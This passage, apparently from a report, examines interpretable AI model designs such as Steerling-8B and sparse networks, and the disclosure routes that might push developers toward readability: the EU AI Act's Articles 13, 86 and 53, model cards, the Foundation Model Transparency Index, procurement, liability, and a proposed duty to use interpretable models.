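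Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the shortfall does not isolate the effect of making the model readable. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They report that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B, and they calculate that it would make up less than 1% in a model the size leading companies build.

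The larger models were also more readable by the company's measures. For example, they recognised concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These measures describe the model's internal organisation but do not test whether a person who sees the concepts can predict what the model will write, the kind of test the Las Vegas study ran for the car. Outside use has been limited so far. In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only product based on the model.

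### The distance from leading models

None of these designs has been shown to work near the scale of the leading models. Steerling-8B comes closest. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per weight per token, which for its eight billion weights and 1.35 trillion tokens gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²²

That is about a fifth of the figure the same rule gives for GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

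Madsen and colleagues do not describe a technical barrier to a larger version. They say the main obstacle was the lack of a large enough library of concepts, which they have now built. They predict that the penalty for making models readable will stay small, but they base this on models no larger than Steerling-8B, and only a much larger training run could confirm it.

CW-Net is limited by the supply of labelled concepts. Kenny and colleagues trained it on up to three million labelled driving scenes to cover ten concepts, and suggest that covering more concepts might require a method that needs no labels.

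Gao and colleagues at OpenAI are much more pessimistic about their own design. They write that sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that using this method to train a leading model that is readable will be infeasible. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger networks.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models as readable counterparts to ordinary ones, with connecting layers that translate between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. A counterpart that covered only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, might be affordable even for a leading model. But the researchers think more capable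 models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case cheaper computation would not make those models readable.

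## Disclosure rules and what they change in design

Guide Labs and Motional chose to make their models more readable. Other developers may do so only if someone outside the company demands information. Such a demand affects design when developers expect it early and find that a readable system is the cheapest way to meet it. In credit scoring, for example, American lenders have to give refused applicants specific reasons, so Equifax constrained its neural network to produce them.

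There are five main ways to create a demand of this kind:

| Route | Who must act | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators, then the companies that build and use AI | Instructions, documentation, explanations of decisions |
| Procurement | Buyers such as banks, hospitals and public bodies | Contract terms that a vendor has to meet |
| Liability | Courts and the people who sue | Evidence of how a system caused harm |
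| Publication norms | Researchers, journals and companies | Papers, code, data and test results |
| Public comparison | Independent graders | Scores for every company on the same questions |

The largest attempt to require disclosure by law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. If a software firm had built Bank B's network and sold it to the bank, the firm would be the provider, the bank would be the deployer, and Ana would be the person affected.

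### Article 13 and high-risk systems

The Act sets design rules for high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems listed in Annex III, which includes those used for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. *Article 13*, as currently published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions need to include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable".

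How much Article 13 requires depends on what "interpreting" an output means. Suppose the provider of Bank B's network states in the instructions that applicants who score below zero default at least one time in ten, that the network was right about 88% of past loans, and that it is less reliable for the self-employed. A loan officer then knows what Ana's score of −0.3 means and when to doubt such a score, but not why she got it. These instructions would be enough under a weak reading of Article 13.

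artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* supports a stronger reading. This passage from the Act's preamble says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties themselves, and the technical standards that might settle the question are late.

That delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amendment published in July 2026, the AI Omnibus, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, which would include a pneumonia model sold as a medical device, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It is therefore too early to tell whether Article 13 changes how companies build their systems.

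An older French rule gives some reason for doubt. When a public body bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, it must be able to explain to that person, in detail and in plain terms, how the algorithm handled the case. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) cites a 2023 study of administrations that calculate payments with simple rules and still cannot explain the results. Their programs have no learned weights, but the code is decades old, and programmers have added each change in the law as another layer, until nobody can follow the whole. The duty to explain had not led the administrations to rebuild these programs, perhaps because rebuilding costs far more than sending people unhelpful explanations. American lenders had an easier task in 1976 because their scorecards were short tables that they could already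 read.

### Article 86 and the person affected

Article 13 serves the bank, but the European Commission's *Article 86* gives Ana a right of her own. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly harms someone's interests, that person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

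Bank B might write to Ana that a program scored her application using her income, debts and payment record, and that a loan officer refused it because the score was below zero. The letter would describe the program's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but Ana would not learn from it that the problem was the 45% of her income she spends on debts. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The letter would fail that test because Ana would not know which figure to dispute. However, Article 86 does not expressly require an explanation of how the model reached its score.

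Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's top court had already found that data protection law gives people a fairly strong right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is therefore likely to have limited practical effect. It could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision but relies on a program's score.

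The bank may also be unable to answer. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that a deployer cannot disclose information it does not have. A bank that bought its model may know little more about it than the instructions contain. The right to an explanation is therefore limited by what the provider built and handed over.

The starting date of Article 86 is also awkward. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and FPF does not list it among the postponed rules. Ana may therefore have had a right since August that covers hardly any systems until December 2027, and it is unclear how a court would treat a request made before then.

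### Article 53 and general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must produce:

- technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, which authorities can request;
- documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
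- a public summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights and design are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The article protects trade secrets in the documentation, and only the training summary has to be public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for that summary.

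Nothing on this list explains an individual output. This matters most when a company builds a high-risk system on a language model. The company receives documentation that is supposed to help it meet its own duties, including those in Article 13. But if the engineers who trained the model cannot tell why it gave an answer, they cannot give the company the reason, and the company cannot pass it on to Ana.

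These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

### Model cards

Companies published documentation about their models before any law required it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data its developers used, and its accuracy, with separate results for different groups of people.

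A card for Bank B's network might state that the network is for personal loans to adults, that the bank trained it on 40,000 past loans, and that it is wrong about 8% of applicants over 30 and 14% of younger ones. A regulator could ask about the difference, and another bank might decide not to buy the network. If Ana is 26, she learns that the network is wrong more often about people her age, but not whether it was wrong about her or which of her figures lowered her score.

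A better card would not solve this, because the card describes thousands of cases together and Ana's question concerns one. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that transparency can simply mean making information available as it is. Someone still has to turn it into a form a particular reader can understand. With a learned model, that step may be impossible even when every document is public.

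### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to compare companies' disclosures. ("Foundation model" means much the same as general-purpose model.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much energy training took, and another for a policy that protects whistleblowers.

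Two researchers independently score each company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into replying.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who gathered the information |
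|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the change in method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, which led them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. A company used to get a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The researchers also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from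 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its 2025 score was the third highest. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two by 2025. But the questions and the companies changed between editions, so the 17-point fall does not measure how much openness declined.

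None of the Index's 100 indicators measures whether a company can explain an output. The closest one measures whether users can see the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, but that text can leave out the factor that decided the answer. IBM earned 95 points for Granite 3.3, a language model whose weights are no easier to interpret than those of its rivals. A company could score 100 with a model that nobody understands, so the Index gives developers no reason to build one that people can understand.

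The Index has changed only companies' paperwork, though some of the changes are valuable. After the 2024 edition, companies set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. In 2025, eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, some of them for the first time. Wan and colleagues thought the EU's rules had so far had little effect on how open companies were, but had influenced the content of what they disclosed. Google, for instance, added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, matching a category in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, helped to write that code.

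Public comparison has not stopped companies from retreating on safety either. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, but a poor grade does a company little harm if its main rivals do no better. In the edition covered by WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), no company got more than a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

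### Buyers, courts and publishers

Buyers have more leverage, because they can refuse to pay. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want to know about a model's data and tests because they take on its risks when they build on it. Amazon is an exception, since it sells mainly to businesses but scored 39.

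Business customers could also ask for readability. Beaudouin and colleagues note that a buyer may require explanations before certifying a system as safe, and that a vendor who cannot provide them cannot sell it. Because this demand comes before the sale, the vendor can still change the design. But the Index measures only disclosure, and in the 2026 British survey most financial firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for their most important supplied systems. Such contracts can cover accuracy and support without requiring the vendor to explain any decision.

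Lawsuits can force companies to reveal what they would never publish. Much of what outsiders know about Google's ranking signals comes from an antitrust case. But the fear of lawsuits also discourages voluntary disclosure. Wan and colleagues cite copyright cases as a reason for silence about training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of risks at release. Good results on abilities help companies sell a model, but a plaintiff could use a published risk against them. Liability would favour readable designs if courts treated a company's inability to explain a harmful decision as evidence against the company.

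Researchers and the companies that employ them set publication norms. "Open" now usually means that a company lets people download a model's weights, as with Qwen3-32B, but this does not make the model easier to interpret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller openness is possible: the same report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. Of the companies in the Transparency Index, only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the companies' own tests of a model's abilities.

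### A duty to use interpretable models

Lawmakers could regulate the model itself instead of the documents about it. In her 2019 article, Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring companies that use a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

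The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril renewed the proposal in 2026. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes him as saying that legislators could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. He sees the obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that a person can apply in their head.

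The harder problem is proving equal performance. Suppose Bank B tests its network on 1,000 past applicants and an additive model on another 1,000. The network is right about 90% and the additive model about 89%. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.027

The network could therefore be anywhere from 3.7 percentage points better to 1.7 points worse. If the law treats models as equal when the black box is less than two points better, the regulator cannot prove that these two are equal and the bank cannot prove otherwise, so whichever has the burden of proof loses. With 100,000 applicants in each test, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.27 points, and the additive model clearly qualifies. The pneumonia researchers had the same difficulty in 1997, when they calculated that they might need millions of patients to tell some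 of their models apart.

The two-point limit is also a policy choice. Each point of accuracy lost means 1,000 more mistakes per 100,000 applicants, and legislators would have to decide whether readable decisions are worth those mistakes. Ordinary tests may undervalue readability, however. Models scored better on the pneumonia records if they rated asthmatics as low-risk, and people could find and repair that fault only in a model they could read.

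A bank that prefers its network has little reason to build a good additive model for comparison, and a badly built one will lose. This is a problem with giving the bank the burden of proof, though doing so seems natural because the bank has the data and wants to use the network. FICO's 2018 competition suggests a remedy. A regulator could have lenders release anonymised records and let outside teams look for a readable model that performs as well as the network. This would work for standard products such as home loans, but less well for a small hospital with few patients, or where even anonymised records could identify people.

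The law would also need to define "interpretable". A rule list with five conditions qualifies, but a tree with 200 conditions or an additive model with 4,000 terms may not. A practical test is Michie's strictest criterion, that people who study the model do better on new cases than people who study only the data.

The rule would have little direct effect on large language models, because no interpretable model writes text or programs as well, and even Steerling-8B is only partly readable. But models should be compared on the task they are used for. If a bank uses a language model to decide on loans from three figures, an additive model is a direct alternative. If the bank uses it to read applicants' letters, a readable model could still make the final decision from the facts the language model extracts, although the extraction would remain opaque. The rule would mainly stop companies from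 using language models where they don't need them.

Kayser-Bril's commercial objection has some merit but is overstated. FICO has sold points tables since the 1950s, and lenders paid for the data and testing behind them. But the tables stayed valuable partly because they were secret. A vendor that had to publish its rule list would find it harder to charge for each use, so public bodies might have to pay for the research instead of the product.

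### The case for keeping things back

Companies most often defend secrecy by pointing to competition. Developers spend enormous sums on computing power, and revealing how they use it may help their rivals. IBM's record weakens this argument, because the company disclosed all the information about data and computing that the Transparency Index covers and remained in business. But IBM estimates that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, so it had less to protect than the companies with the most powerful models. Some refusals had nothing to do with secrets; one company told the researchers that its staff were too busy to write a report.

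Security is a better reason for withholding some details, such as the exact defences around a model's weights, but a general description of those defences seems to do little harm. Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their weights, though they cite security when they decline to answer other questions in the Index.

Openness can also help people cheat. Google withholds its ranking formula partly because content farms would exploit it. Similarly, once an AI company publishes its test questions so that others can check the results, the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Giving the questions only to independent evaluators avoids part of the problem, but the public then has to trust the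 evaluators.

Another objection is that disclosure produces documents instead of understanding. All 13 companies earned points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes, which they had commercial or legal reasons to publish anyway. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs, including the cost of creating and storing records of decisions. They also want explanations to suit their audience. The driver of a partly automated car needs to know at once that the car has not recognised a cyclist, while an engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed log. A rule that only demands more information could lead to the driver being given the log instead of a timely warning.
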